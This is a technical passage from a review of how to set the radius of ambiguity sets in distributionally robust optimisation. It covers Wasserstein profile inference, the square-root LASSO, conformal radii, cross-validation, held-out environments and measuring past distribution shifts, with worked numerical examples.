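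The dimension of the data disappears from the exponent because the requirement now involves only as many equations as the model has parameters. By the central limit theorem, the average gradient at $\theta^\star$ differs from zero by order $1/\sqrt n$, and moving each data point by a distance of that order is enough to make it zero. When the data have more than two dimensions and the sample is large, the resulting ball almost never contains a continuous population distribution, which is still about $n^{-1/d}$ from the empirical distribution.

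Unlike the limit in empirical likelihood, the limit of the Wasserstein profile function usually depends on quantities that the user has to estimate, such as $\sigma$ in the example of the mean.

### Linear regression and the square-root LASSO

Linear regression is a familiar example of what the radius does. The model predicts an outcome $Y$ from a vector $X$ of $d$ inputs as $\beta^\top X$, with squared error as the loss. Blanchet and colleagues let the inputs move, measure that movement by squared distance, and keep the outcomes fixed.

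Moving the input of example $i$ by $\Delta_i$ changes its prediction error by $\beta^\top\Delta_i$. If distance means the largest change in any one input, this is at most $\|\beta\|_1$ times the distance moved, where $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The budget limits the root mean square of the distances to $\sqrt\delta$, so the root mean square error can rise by at most $\sqrt\delta\,\|\beta\|_1$. It rises by exactly that much when each point moves in proportion to its own error. Hence

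$$\max_{Q:\,D_2(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q(Y-\beta^\top X)^2=\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}_n(\beta)}+\sqrt\delta\,\|\beta\|_1\right)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_n$ is the mean squared error on the sample. Minimising the expression in brackets is the square-root LASSO, an established method that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Its penalty weight $\lambda$, which users ordinarily tune, equals $\sqrt\delta$ and is therefore the radius. For logistic regression with a cost of order 1, a similar argument gives the usual penalised method with $\lambda=\delta$. Both penalties shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

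The profile function now supplies a value for $\lambda$. For normal noise and inputs scaled to have mean square one, Blanchet and colleagues obtain

$$\lambda=\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With a million examples, 100 inputs and $\alpha=0.05$, the penalty is 0.0096, whereas the concentration factor was 0.87. Doubling the number of inputs raises the penalty by only 5%. The noise level does not appear in the formula, so nobody has to estimate it. The factor $\pi/(\pi-2)$ is about 2.75, but the bound behind the formula seems to need only its square root, about 1.66, so the published penalty errs on the side of caution.

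Statisticians had already arrived at penalties of this form by other routes, which is some evidence that the weakened demand is sensible. Blanchet and colleagues tested the profile penalty on simulated data with 300 inputs, of which three mattered, and noise with a variance of 100. With 350 training examples, the average squared error on new data was 123 for the profile penalty, 117 for a cross-validated penalty and 703 for ordinary least squares. With 10,000 examples, the profile penalty had the lowest error at 106, followed by ordinary least squares at 108 and the cross-validated penalty at 113. On a medical dataset with 64 predictors and 142 training examples, cross-validation did slightly better than the profile penalty, at 0.57 against 0.60. The profile method is therefore about as accurate as cross-validation but needs only a single fit. In the simulations, the worst-case loss was above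 the lowest achievable loss in 96% to 98% of runs, against a target of 95%.

*Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen, 2021) turns the method into a general procedure. The user first trains the model in the ordinary way and estimates the covariance of its loss gradients. The user then simulates normal draws with that covariance to get the quantile $\eta$, and retrains the model with budget $\eta/n$ for a transport cost of order 2.

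They also show that if the budget shrinks more slowly than $1/n$, the robust parameters approach $\theta^\star$ more slowly than those from ordinary training. At the concentration rate, halving the robust parameters' error takes $2^d$ times as much data. If the budget shrinks faster than $1/n$, robust training becomes indistinguishable from ordinary training. At exactly $1/n$, it moves the parameters by an amount comparable to their sampling error, towards values that make the loss less sensitive to changes in the data. In a regression on two inputs with a correlation of 0.95 or −0.95, this made the estimates vary much less between samples of 100 but also pulled them towards zero.

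### Guarantees for finite samples

Unlike concentration bounds, the standard theory of profile inference assumes that the dimension is fixed and the sample size grows to infinity, but many users of robust methods have few examples and many dimensions. Its confidence statement also concerns the best parameters, while a developer may care more about an upper bound on the loss of the trained model.

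Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, addresses both points. With a radius $r_n$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and suitable conditions on the population and the losses, the following holds with high probability for all parameters at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^\star}\ell(\theta,Z)\;\le\;\max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_n)\le r_n}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta,Z)+\varepsilon_n,$$

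where $\varepsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$. The proof does not try to place the population inside the ball. For a small radius, the worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus the radius times the variation of the loss, meaning its steepest slope for order 1 and the root mean square of its gradient for order 2. Gao shows that the same variation limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true loss. A margin proportional to it is therefore enough, and the margin can shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ even though the distance to the population does not.

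The remainder $\varepsilon_n$ means that the worst-case loss is only approximately an upper limit. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove it. They also allow the radius to stay fixed as the sample grows, which matters more for distribution shift. Let $\rho_n$ be a sampling allowance of order $1/\sqrt n$. For any radius $r$ in a permitted range, the worst-case loss around the sample is, with high probability, at least the expected loss under every distribution $Q$ for which

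$$W_2(P^\star,Q)^2\;\le\; r\,(r-\rho_n).$$

If $r$ equals $\rho_n$, the right-hand side is zero and the guarantee covers only the population. If $r$ is much larger than $\rho_n$, nearly all of the radius is available for shift. Azizian and colleagues define $W_2$ as the square root of half the mean squared distance moved. In the running example, ordinary and hard requests are one unit apart and a tenth of the probability moves between them, so the shift has size $\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.224$. If the sampling allowance $\rho_n$ is 0.01, a radius of 0.229 covers both the shift and the sampling error.

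The permitted range ends at about half the critical radius. At the critical radius, the budget is large enough to move all the probability to the worst possible outcomes for some model under consideration. Beyond it, the worst case for that model is its highest loss, whatever the data. For the model in the example, moving all ordinary requests to the hard kind takes a radius of $\sqrt{0.45}=0.67$, so 0.229 is well inside the range.

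These results have conditions that limit their direct use. Azizian and colleagues assume independent examples from a bounded, convex region and losses that are twice differentiable with bounded derivatives. A count of failures is not differentiable, so the theorem would apply only to a smooth substitute. The sampling allowance contains constants that depend on the unknown population and the class of models, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the radius should scale than for calculating its value. The following year, *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) still described an exact bound at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate in a general setting as an open goal and aimed to provide one.

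### The radius implied by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which sets error margins from past errors, offers a way to compute a numerical radius with almost no assumptions. A developer scores each of $K$ calibration examples, for example by the size of the model's error, and looks for a threshold that a new score will fall below 90% of the time. The 90th percentile of the calibration scores is too low in about half of all samples, so conformal prediction uses a somewhat higher percentile.

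In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare this with a robust method that keeps the 90th percentile and adds a radius to its value. They use the Wasserstein distance of infinite order, which is the longest distance any probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For single-number scores, this distance equals the largest gap between matching percentiles of the two distributions.

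To be 95% confident that the threshold is high enough, one version of conformal prediction raises the level by $\epsilon=\sqrt{\ln(1/0.05)/(2K)}$. For 1,000 scores this is 0.039, so the developer uses the 93.9th percentile. The gap between the 90th and 93.9th percentiles is a length in the units of the score, and Long and colleagues suggest it as a reference or starting value for the radius. To first order,

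$$r\approx\frac{\epsilon}{f},$$

where $f$ is the density of scores at the 90th percentile. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the density is 1 and the radius is 0.039. For standard normal scores the density is 0.18, which gives 0.22. The conformal thresholds in their simulations were on average about 0.27 above the true 90th percentile, because the normal density keeps falling beyond that point.

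This radius corrects only one percentile, so it does not certify that the population lies in the ball. For that, every percentile of the sample must be within $r$ of the matching population percentile, including those in regions where scores are sparse. Long and colleagues give a radius that guarantees this with 95% confidence, $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)/(2K)}/m$, where $m$ is the lowest density anywhere in the range of the scores. For normal scores cut off at $-1$ and 1, with 1,000 examples, the conformal radius is about 0.09 and the certified one is 0.12. Without the cut-off there is no certified radius, because normal scores have no upper limit and their distribution is therefore infinitely far from any finite sample in this distance. A conformal correction of 0.27 still protects the 90th percentile in that case.

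A developer who needs only a threshold for new data from the same population can therefore use conformal prediction directly, which Long and colleagues recommend as the default. They find a case for the robust version when calibration scores are few or have long tails. With fewer than 170 scores, the conformal method above returns an infinite threshold, and a sharper version does so below 29. With 1,000 normally distributed scores, a tuned radius gave an average threshold of 1.40, compared with 1.55 for the conformal method and a true value of 1.28. But they used the true distribution, which a developer does not have, to confirm that this radius met the 95% target.

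### Which shifts these balls contain

A Wasserstein ball can account for a rare dangerous error that the test happened to miss, which reweighting the sample cannot do. If the requests that cause the error lie within one unit of requests in the sample, a ball of radius 0.006 includes distributions in which they make up 0.6% of the total. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy thought that including points outside the sample might improve coverage where empirical likelihood falls short, but they did not test this systematically.

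A radius that covers sampling error can be too small to cover a change in the mix of requests. Suppose there are only two kinds of request, easy and hard, one unit apart. The Wasserstein distance between sample and population is then the difference between their shares of hard requests. For 10,000 requests, a radius of 0.0059 contains the population 95% of the time. If the failure rate on each kind is known, the worst-case overall rate within that radius is 3.9%. Doubling the hard share from 0.1 to 0.2 is a shift of 17 times the radius and raises the failure rate to 5.6%. The chi-square radius was too small by a factor of 289, or 17 squared, which is an equivalent shortfall because chi-square divergence grows with the square of the shift. The concentration radius in 100 dimensions would be large enough for this shift, but only because high-dimensional samples are sparse, which is unrelated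 to how the mix changes in deployment.

Some shifts lie outside the ball at every radius. The regression cost that leads to the square-root LASSO assigns infinite cost to any change in the outcomes, and so does the logistic version. If a developer uses the logistic version to predict which requests will fail, and 3.8% of requests in the sample failed, then every distribution in the ball also has a failure rate of 3.8%. A deployment with a rate of 5.6% is infinitely far away.

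For shifts that the cost does allow, Long and colleagues split the radius into one part for sampling error and another, $\eta$, for distribution shift. In the two-kind example these would be 0.0059 and 0.1. The developer can calculate the first part from the sample. To choose $\eta$, Long and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge, using additional validation data, or trying a range of values to see how much caution each one adds.

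## Tuning the radius by cross-validation and on held-out shifts

Many practitioners tune the radius like any other hyperparameter. They try several values, measure how each resulting model performs on held-out data, and keep the best. The argument for this is that the radius should be chosen by measured performance. A 95% confidence level is a convention that doesn't depend on the loss or the model's purpose, and Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, call such choices "open loop" for that reason. Tuning also avoids the unknown constants in concentration bounds, and it works the same way for every distance.

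A developer who tunes the radius on validation data from the same population as the training data learns how much protection against sampling error is worth, but nothing about distribution shift. Validation data from another population provide information about only one particular shift.

### Resampling from the same data

The simplest procedure is the holdout method. A developer sets aside part of the sample, say a fifth, trains a model on the rest at each of several candidate radii, and keeps the radius whose model has the lowest average loss on the part set aside. In $k$-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the sample into $k$ equal parts and repeats the procedure $k$ times, setting aside a different part each time.

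*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* applies both a single holdout split and $k$-fold cross-validation to a portfolio problem, in which an investor divides money among several assets after seeing a limited number of past returns. In the $k$-fold version, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn average the best radii from the $k$ folds and solve the robust problem again at that average, using the whole sample, so the result depends less on any one split. Each fold trains on fewer examples than the final model does. If the right radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, five-fold cross-validation therefore gives a radius about 12% too large, which hardly matters.

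Gotoh, Kim and Lim used the bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by drawing $n$ examples from the original sample with replacement. They train on each resample and score the result on the original sample. Instead of fixing a radius, they charge for distance. Written for losses, and with the KL divergence, their problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_Q\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta,Z)-\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P_n)\Big\}.$$

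As $\delta$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary training. A larger $\delta$ reduces the penalty on distance, so the worst distribution lies further away. Each $\delta$ corresponds to a radius, which for small $\delta$ is about $\tfrac12\delta^2$ times the variance of the loss. In the running example, $\delta=4.5$ makes the worst distribution exactly the one that doubles the share of hard requests. The value of $\delta$ depends on the units of the loss, so values from different problems are not comparable. If the developer counted failures in percentage points, for example, the same distribution would need $\delta=0.045$.

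In one of their experiments, they fit a logistic regression with ten inputs to 569 cases from a breast-cancer dataset. Over 25 resamples, the average log-likelihood was highest at $\delta=0.2$, where it was 1.1% better than with ordinary training and its variance was about 33% lower. At $\delta=0.4$, the average matched that of ordinary training, but the variance was almost 40% lower.

In the other example, an investor chooses among ten industry portfolios using 50 monthly returns. Over 50 resamples, every positive $\delta$ gave lower average utility than ordinary optimisation. An investor who tuned for average utility would therefore choose no robustness, even though 50 observations are very few for estimating the joint distribution of ten returns. But $\delta=3$ cut the variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by only 0.07%.

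The lower variance limits how much the loss can rise under shift. By the square-root formula for the worst-case loss, a 42% cut in variance makes this worst-case rise 24% smaller at any small chi-square radius. A developer who looks only at the average loss misses this benefit.

### The mean-variance frontier

Gotoh and colleagues prove that both experiments are typical. For small $\delta$ and large samples, moving from ordinary to robust training changes the expected loss and the variance of the loss on new data by approximately

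$$\Delta\,\text{mean}\approx\frac{c}{2}\,\delta^2-\frac{\rho}{2n}\,\delta,\qquad \Delta\,\text{variance}\approx-2c\,\delta,$$

where $c$ is positive and both $c$ and $\rho$ depend on the problem. The reason for the different powers of $\delta$ is simple. At the best parameters the slope of the expected loss is zero, so a small step away from them costs an amount proportional to the square of the step. The variance is not at its lowest there, so the same step reduces it in proportion to the step itself.

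The term with $\rho$ comes from sampling error. Parameters fitted to a finite sample scatter around the best ones, which raises the expected loss by an amount of order $1/n$, and robust training can make this increase slightly smaller or larger. A small $\delta$ improves even the average loss when $\rho$ is positive, as it did on the breast-cancer data, but not when $\rho$ is negative.

These formulas also explain why tuning on data without shift tends to give a radius near zero. If we ignore the remainder terms, the expected loss is lowest at $\delta=\rho/(2cn)$ when $\rho$ is positive and at zero otherwise. The corresponding radius is proportional to $\delta^2$, so it shrinks like $1/n^2$, while a confidence radius for an f-divergence shrinks only like $1/n$. With enough data, a developer who tunes for the average loss gets even less robustness than one who sets the radius from a confidence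 level.

This argument assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and many more examples than parameters. It fails for models that overfit badly. In the earlier regression simulation with 300 inputs and 350 training examples, the cross-validated penalty, which amounts to a Wasserstein radius, did far better than no penalty. Cross-validation works well for choosing how much regularisation a small sample needs.

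Cross-validation cannot help with a shift that the sample doesn't contain. In the running example, the steadier model fails equally often on both kinds of request, but the original model beats it by 0.7 percentage points on validation requests from the base distribution. If the two models' errors were independent, chance would reverse this ranking less than 1% of the time with 10,000 validation requests. The robust rule switches to the steadier model at a chi-square radius of 0.017, so the developer would choose a smaller radius, whatever happens in deployment.

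To avoid this, Gotoh and colleagues propose plotting the mean reward against its variance for a range of $\delta$, a curve they call the robust mean-variance frontier. They solve the robust problem on each bootstrap resample at every $\delta$ on a grid, then compute the mean and variance of each solution's reward on the original sample. For each $\delta$, they average the means over the resamples. To get the variance, they average the individual variances and add the variance of the means between resamples, which accounts for instability in the fitted solution. In an inventory simulation with a known demand distribution, the shape of the bootstrap frontier came closer to that of the true frontier as the number of observations grew from 10 to 50.

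The user still has to pick a point on the curve. For the portfolio, Gotoh and colleagues judged values of $\delta$ between 2 and 5 reasonable, because beyond 5 the variance falls more slowly and the loss of utility grows. Near the start of the curve, the formulas above imply that at a given $\delta$ the user gives up $\delta/2$ units of mean to reduce the variance by one more unit. Choosing a point therefore means deciding how much mean to give up per unit of variance. That rate may be easier to discuss than a distance, but resampling cannot determine what it should be.

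They then compared these values with those from confidence levels. Ambiguity sets that contain the whole distribution with 90%, 95% and 99% confidence correspond to $\delta$ of 55, 58 and 63, all at the very cautious end of the frontier. These sets use 49 degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom, the 95% radius would be about 17 times smaller, and $\delta$ would be roughly 14 if the variance of the reward stayed about the same, which is much closer to their range but still above it.

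They also tested the portfolios on three later periods of 50 months, running up to March 1985. In each, a larger $\delta$ gave lower average utility and lower variance, as on the bootstrap frontier. Markets change over 13 years and nobody used the later returns to choose $\delta$, so this is mildly encouraging, though it supports the shape of the trade-off between utility and variance more than any particular value of $\delta$.

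### Choosing on held-out shifts

A developer with data from several hospitals, regions or years can test robustness to shift more directly. In leave-one-environment-out selection, the developer trains on all environments but one, measures the loss on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment in turn. With $K$ environments, the chosen radius is

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\;\frac1K\sum_{e=1}^{K}L_e\big(\hat\theta_{-e}(r)\big),$$

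where $\hat\theta_{-e}(r)$ is the model trained at radius $r$ without environment $e$, and $L_e$ is its average loss there. The developer then trains a final model on all $K$ environments at radius $\hat r$. This differs from measuring how far apart the environments are, because only the effect on performance counts. A large shift that leaves the loss unchanged has no influence on the choice.

This formula averages over the sites, but the developer could instead go by the worst site, and the choice can change the radius. Suppose three sites send hard requests at rates of 8%, 12% and 16%, and for simplicity the developer only has to choose between the two models from the running example. The original model fails on 3.4%, 4.2% and 4.9% of requests at the three sites. Its average of 4.2% is lower than the steadier model's 4.5%, so averaging selects the original model and a radius below 0.017.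 Going by the worst site selects the steadier model and a radius above 0.017. The developer cannot use these sites to choose between radii of 0.02 and 2, because both select the steadier model.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, a 2020 paper by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, showed how much such rules matter. It introduced DomainBed, a set of image-classification tasks with several environments each, and compared methods for coping with new environments under three selection rules. The first rule validates on held-back data from the training environments, the second leaves out one training environment at a time, and the third validates on data from the test environment. On a task with coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a predictor that works equally well in every environment, beat ordinary training by about ten percentage points under the third rule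 but by less than one point under the first. Across all the tasks, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and the same seems true of a robust method without a rule for choosing its radius.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) ran a similar comparison on tabular data in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a natural shift, such as predicting income in a new region or predicting whether students at new schools will answer the next question correctly. They compared 19 methods, including robust training with chi-square balls and with CVaR, which minimises the average of the worst losses, taken over a fixed fraction of the data. In their setting, the developer has no data from the test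 domain.

No method consistently beat the baselines. Robust methods reduced the shift gap, the difference in accuracy between the training and test domains, but they also lowered accuracy in the training domain. A smaller gap does not always mean a better model. The steadier model in the running example has no gap and does better than the original model once the hard share doubles. A model that failed on 6% of both kinds would also have no gap, but it would do worse than the original model both before and after the doubling.

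Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy in the training domain and the change in the label distribution together explain 99% of the variance in test-domain accuracy. Most of that variance is probably between tasks, since the gap between training-domain and test-domain accuracy for a tuned tree-based model ranges from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Differences of a point or two between radii could easily fall within the remaining 1%. The finding still suggests that a developer with limited time should improve ordinary accuracy before tuning the radius.

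### Gains within a state and losses between states

Average accuracy is a harsh test for methods designed to protect the worst-off cases. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, report accuracy by group. They mainly study a way to adapt tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and predict on a new table by reading its labelled rows. Their comparisons also include neural networks trained with standard f-divergence balls.

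One of their tasks is to predict from US census records whether someone earns more than \$50,000. They split the test data into four groups by sex and income, and separately by race and income, and record the accuracy of the worst group in each split. In three settings they train and test the model within one state, and in the other three they train it in one state and test it in another (Arizona to Massachusetts, Massachusetts to Michigan, and Michigan to Arizona). The table gives averages over each set of three, in per cent.

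| Training method | Worst group, same state | Worst group, new state | Mean over groups, same state | Mean over groups, new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 62.6 | 77.9 | 77.2 |
| CVaR | 66.4 | 60.9 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Chi-square | 65.0 | 60.9 | 75.9 | 73.4 |
| KL | 65.0 | 61.2 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

On average, all three robust methods do better than ordinary training on the worst group within a state and worse in a new state, but this pattern is uncertain. Within states, all three do better in Arizona and Michigan and worse in Massachusetts. In new states, they do worse in seven of nine comparisons. The differences are 1 to 3 percentage points, about as large as the typical differences between repeated training runs of the same robust method. Kim and colleagues also ran ordinary training themselves but took the robust results from an earlier study by Tong and co-authors, so unequal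 tuning may account for some of the pattern.

The mean over groups falls more clearly, by 1 to 2 points within a state and 2 to 4 points in a new one. The losses in new states exceed the variation between runs. These results give a developer who expects to use a model in another state some reason to avoid a standard f-divergence ball and no reason to prefer one.

This does not count against every robust method. Kim and colleagues' method raises average worst-group accuracy over the unadapted foundation model both within states and between them. Its simplest version, which has no radius, groups similar training examples and trains against the worst mixture of the groups. This version raised the average from 66.8% to 71.1% within states and from 64.2% to 68.3% between them, but it lost 5.4 points on the move from Massachusetts to Michigan. Kim and colleagues suggest that the estimated groups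 may not have matched those used in the test, since the loss disappeared when they supplied the true groups.

### Grids, defaults and matching tests

A search over radii tests only the values on a grid, so the choice of grid can determine the result in advance. Kim and colleagues also tried a chi-square ball with their foundation model and reported that every positive radius they tested lowered average worst-group accuracy. They set the radius through a parameter $\alpha$, with $r=2(1/\alpha-1)^2$ in the normalisation used here. The last two columns below give worst-group accuracy in per cent.

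| $\alpha$ | Chi-square radius | Highest share a 10% group can reach | Five general datasets | Six census settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 47.3 | 65.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 38% | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 74% | 37.8 | 59.4 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 100% | 37.2 | 59.6 |
| 0.1 | 162 | 100% | 37.1 | 60.1 |

The smallest positive radius on this grid is eight times the shift in the running example. At the largest radius, the worst-case distribution can put all its weight on the hardest 0.6% of the examples, many of which may be mislabeled. The experiment is good evidence against large chi-square radii, but the grid has no values of $\alpha$ near 0.8, which a developer would need if they expect a small group's share to double.

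Default radii raise a similar problem. Another version of the method has two radii. One limits how far the representation of each input can move, and Kim and colleagues chose it on a single dataset, the Adult census records. Validation accuracy on the worst estimated group was 70.43% at a radius of 0 and 70.44% at 0.2, and it stayed between 70.37% and 70.44% up to a radius of 1. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1 point. They picked 0.2 and kept it for every other dataset, citing the low sensitivity. That is a reasonable way to save computing time, but these data give no grounds for preferring 0.2 to 0. They took the other radius from an earlier paper, and it sets no limit because it is large enough to allow every mixture of the data sources.

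Theoretical requirements can also determine the radius. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, study several agents that learn by interacting in an environment whose dynamics may change. They note that the guarantee for one earlier method holds only if the radius is below a bound that shrinks as the task gets longer, and they call this restrictive. A radius chosen to meet the conditions of a proof may be much smaller than the deployment requires.

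In their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues use total variation sets around the transition probabilities, which govern what state follows each combination of actions. They report that their robust agents withstand shifts in these probabilities much better than non-robust ones. Because the test changes the same part of the problem that the ambiguity set allows to vary, it is a sensible check that the algorithm works as designed, and a failure would have been serious. But it gives little information about robustness to other changes, such as different rewards or states that never occur in training. Their sets exclude these changes because the agents could not learn about them by interacting with the environment.

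The running example has the same limitation. Suppose a developer trains against changes in the share of hard requests and then tests by raising that share. The steadier model performs better once hard requests exceed about 14% of the total. But testing more shares would not show what happens if users start sending a new kind of request on which the steadier model does badly.

### What a few environments can settle

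Choosing the radius on real held-out shifts avoids some of this circularity, but most developers have few such shifts. In five of the 15 TableShift tasks, the training data contain only one domain, so none can be held out. Even several environments may not include rare shifts. If one deployment in five brings a shift that seriously harms the model, and the environments are a random sample of deployments, four held-out environments will include no such shift 41% of the time. The developer would then choose a radius that is too small, despite having good evidence for it. Hospitals that share data or regions that keep good records are also unlikely to be a random sample. For a general-purpose language model, it is hard to define an environment at all.

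The number of examples in each environment matters too. A developer needs about 3,200 labelled requests from the shifted deployment to separate failure rates of 5.6% and 4.5% by two standard errors, assuming the two models' errors are independent. With 32 requests, the expected difference is about a third of one failure.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 algorithms, including five robust methods, on 7,650 shifts from one US state to another across three prediction tasks. It chose each method's settings using 32 labelled examples from the target state. A developer who can label a few examples after deployment could choose the radius the same way. But the results rely on labels that a developer who has to fix the radius beforehand won't have.

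Even with this help, the robust methods did not clearly outperform the others. Zeng and colleagues turned each record into text, passed it through a language model, and trained a small neural network on the output. Among shifts where the best method led by more than one percentage point, this network was the best in 85% of cases for predicting income, 78% for predicting whether people had moved house, and only 45% for public health insurance. The comparison changes the inputs as well as the training method, so it does not isolate the effect of the radius.

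Zeng and colleagues tested two ways of using 64 labelled examples from the target state. They either used all of them to choose settings, or used half to choose settings and half to continue training the network. Splitting the examples was clearly better on two of the three tasks. Someone with labelled data from the target distribution may therefore gain more by training on some of them than by using them all to tune.

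Choosing the radius on the test shift also inflates the reported result. If ten radii are truly equally good, and each measured accuracy has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best-scoring radius will look about 3 points better than it is. That is more than the average worst-group gain of any robust method within states in the census comparison. Testing on a fresh sample from the same target state would remove this bias, but the radius would still have been chosen with knowledge of that shift.

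The remedy is to choose the radius on some environments and report results on others. Kim and colleagues do this in their transfers between states, using no data from the target state to train or to choose settings. A developer can also nest the procedure by setting aside one environment for the final test, running leave-one-environment-out selection on the rest, and repeating this for every environment. With three environments, each choice of radius then rests on only two held-out shifts, and the developer trains on a single environment for each.

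## Measuring the radius from shifts already seen

Leave-one-environment-out selection uses past shifts to compare trained models. A developer can instead use them to measure how far populations have moved before, and set the radius to match. The argument for this is that a radius meant for distribution shift should come from data about shifts, which a larger sample from the base does not provide. Measuring also takes less compute than tuning, because it does not require training a model at every candidate radius. Measuring shifts in the inputs alone does not require labels either.

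### Why the best radius is the size of the true shift

In most bounds for robust training, a larger radius only weakens the guarantee. It can help in the bound from Li and colleagues, which balances coverage of the target against a penalty for caution. Write $P^\star$ for the base population, $P_T$ for the target, $\Delta=W(P^\star,P_T)$ for the size of the shift, and $\hat\theta_r$ for the model trained at radius $r$. If the data and the loss are bounded and the loss changes at a limited rate, then with high probability

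$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}\ell(\hat\theta_r,Z)\;\le\; J\;+\;L\,\max(\Delta-r,\,0)\;+\;\Lambda_r\;+\;\varepsilon_n .$$

Here $J$ is the lowest expected loss that any candidate model achieves in the base population. The next term is the part of the shift that lies beyond the ball, multiplied by $L$, the maximum rate at which any candidate's loss changes with the data. The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is the difference between the worst-case loss at radius $r$ and the ordinary loss, for the model that is best in the base population. The sampling error $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and does not depend on the radius. Li and colleagues state the result as excess loss over the best model for the target, which subtracts the same number from both sides.

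Increasing the radius $r$ by a small amount raises the penalty by at most $L$ times that amount. Until $r$ reaches the true shift $\Delta$, the same increase lowers the uncovered term by $L$ times that amount, so the bound cannot rise. Beyond $\Delta$, the uncovered term stops falling, so the bound cannot fall. The bound is therefore lowest at $r=\Delta$.

Suppose again that ordinary and hard requests lie one unit apart, so that doubling the hard share is a shift of 0.1. The developer is choosing among the original model, the steadier model, and a third model that fails on 1% of ordinary and 31% of hard requests. The third model's failure rate differs most between the two kinds of request, by 30 points, so $L=0.30$. The original model performs best on the base, and its failure rate differs by 18 points. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is as follows.

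| Radius | Uncovered shift (points) | Penalty (points) | Bound on failure rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 6.8% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 6.2% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.8 | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4% |

When the size of the shift, $\Delta$, is known but its direction is not, Li and colleagues set $r=\Delta$. When only the direction is known, they guess how far the target has moved in that direction and use the distance from the base to this nominal target as the radius. For example, if demand is normally distributed and its mean is expected to rise by 4 units, the radius is 4.

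The bound is better for finding the best radius than for measuring the benefit of robustness. Without the third model, $L$ falls to 0.18 and the bound is 5.6% at every radius up to 0.1, even though robust training switches to the steadier model at a radius of 0.039 and the failure rate in deployment falls to 4.5%. The bound is similarly flat in Li and colleagues' own worked example, where robust training at any radius below 1 gives the same model as ordinary training.

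Li and colleagues simulated a newsvendor problem with two products, setting the radius to the exact size of the shift and drawing 500 random directions for it. Robust orders did better than ordinary ones overall, but not in every direction. They stocked more of the product with the costlier shortages, which lost money when demand rose mainly for the other product. The simulations restricted the ambiguity set to normal distributions with shifted means, because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball of order 1 leaves the order quantities unchanged in this problem, whatever its radius.

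In a second problem, ten stores order stock before demand rises by an uncertain amount. When stock cost 5 per unit in advance and 30 in an emergency, overestimating the rise made the robust plan substantially more expensive than the plan from ordinary training. When the advance price was 20, the extra expense was smaller. Allowing for too large a shift can therefore be worse than allowing for none, so the developer needs a good way to measure the shift.

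### Distances between past populations

The simplest method is to measure the distance from the base to each earlier population and use the largest as the radius. Suppose the base has 10% hard requests and five earlier deployments had 8%, 9%, 11%, 12% and 14%. The largest chi-square divergence is $0.04^2/0.09=0.018$, and the original model's worst-case failure rate at that radius is 4.52%. This is just above the steadier model's 4.5%, so the robust rule selects the steadier model, which is the better one if the hard share later doubles. The choice can depend on a single past deployment, because if the highest share had been 13%, the radius would have been 0.010 and the rule would have kept the original model.

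Sampling error also inflates measured distances. If a developer compares two samples of $n$ requests sorted into $k$ categories, the measured chi-square divergence averages about $2(k-1)/n$ even when nothing has changed. With 10,000 requests in each sample and two categories, that average is 0.0002, which hardly matters. With 1,001 categories it is about 0.2, nearly twice the shift in the running example. Wasserstein distances between samples are also inflated when the data have many dimensions. A developer therefore has to measure something simple, such as the model's error score, which is a single number for each example.

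### The worst-case quantile

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses scores to set a margin of error that holds after a shift. The model outputs a set of possible answers, which should contain the right one with a stated probability, say 95%. Each possible answer has a score that is higher the less probable it is under the model, and the set contains every answer with a score below some threshold. Standard conformal prediction puts the threshold at about the 95th percentile of the scores of correct answers in validation data.

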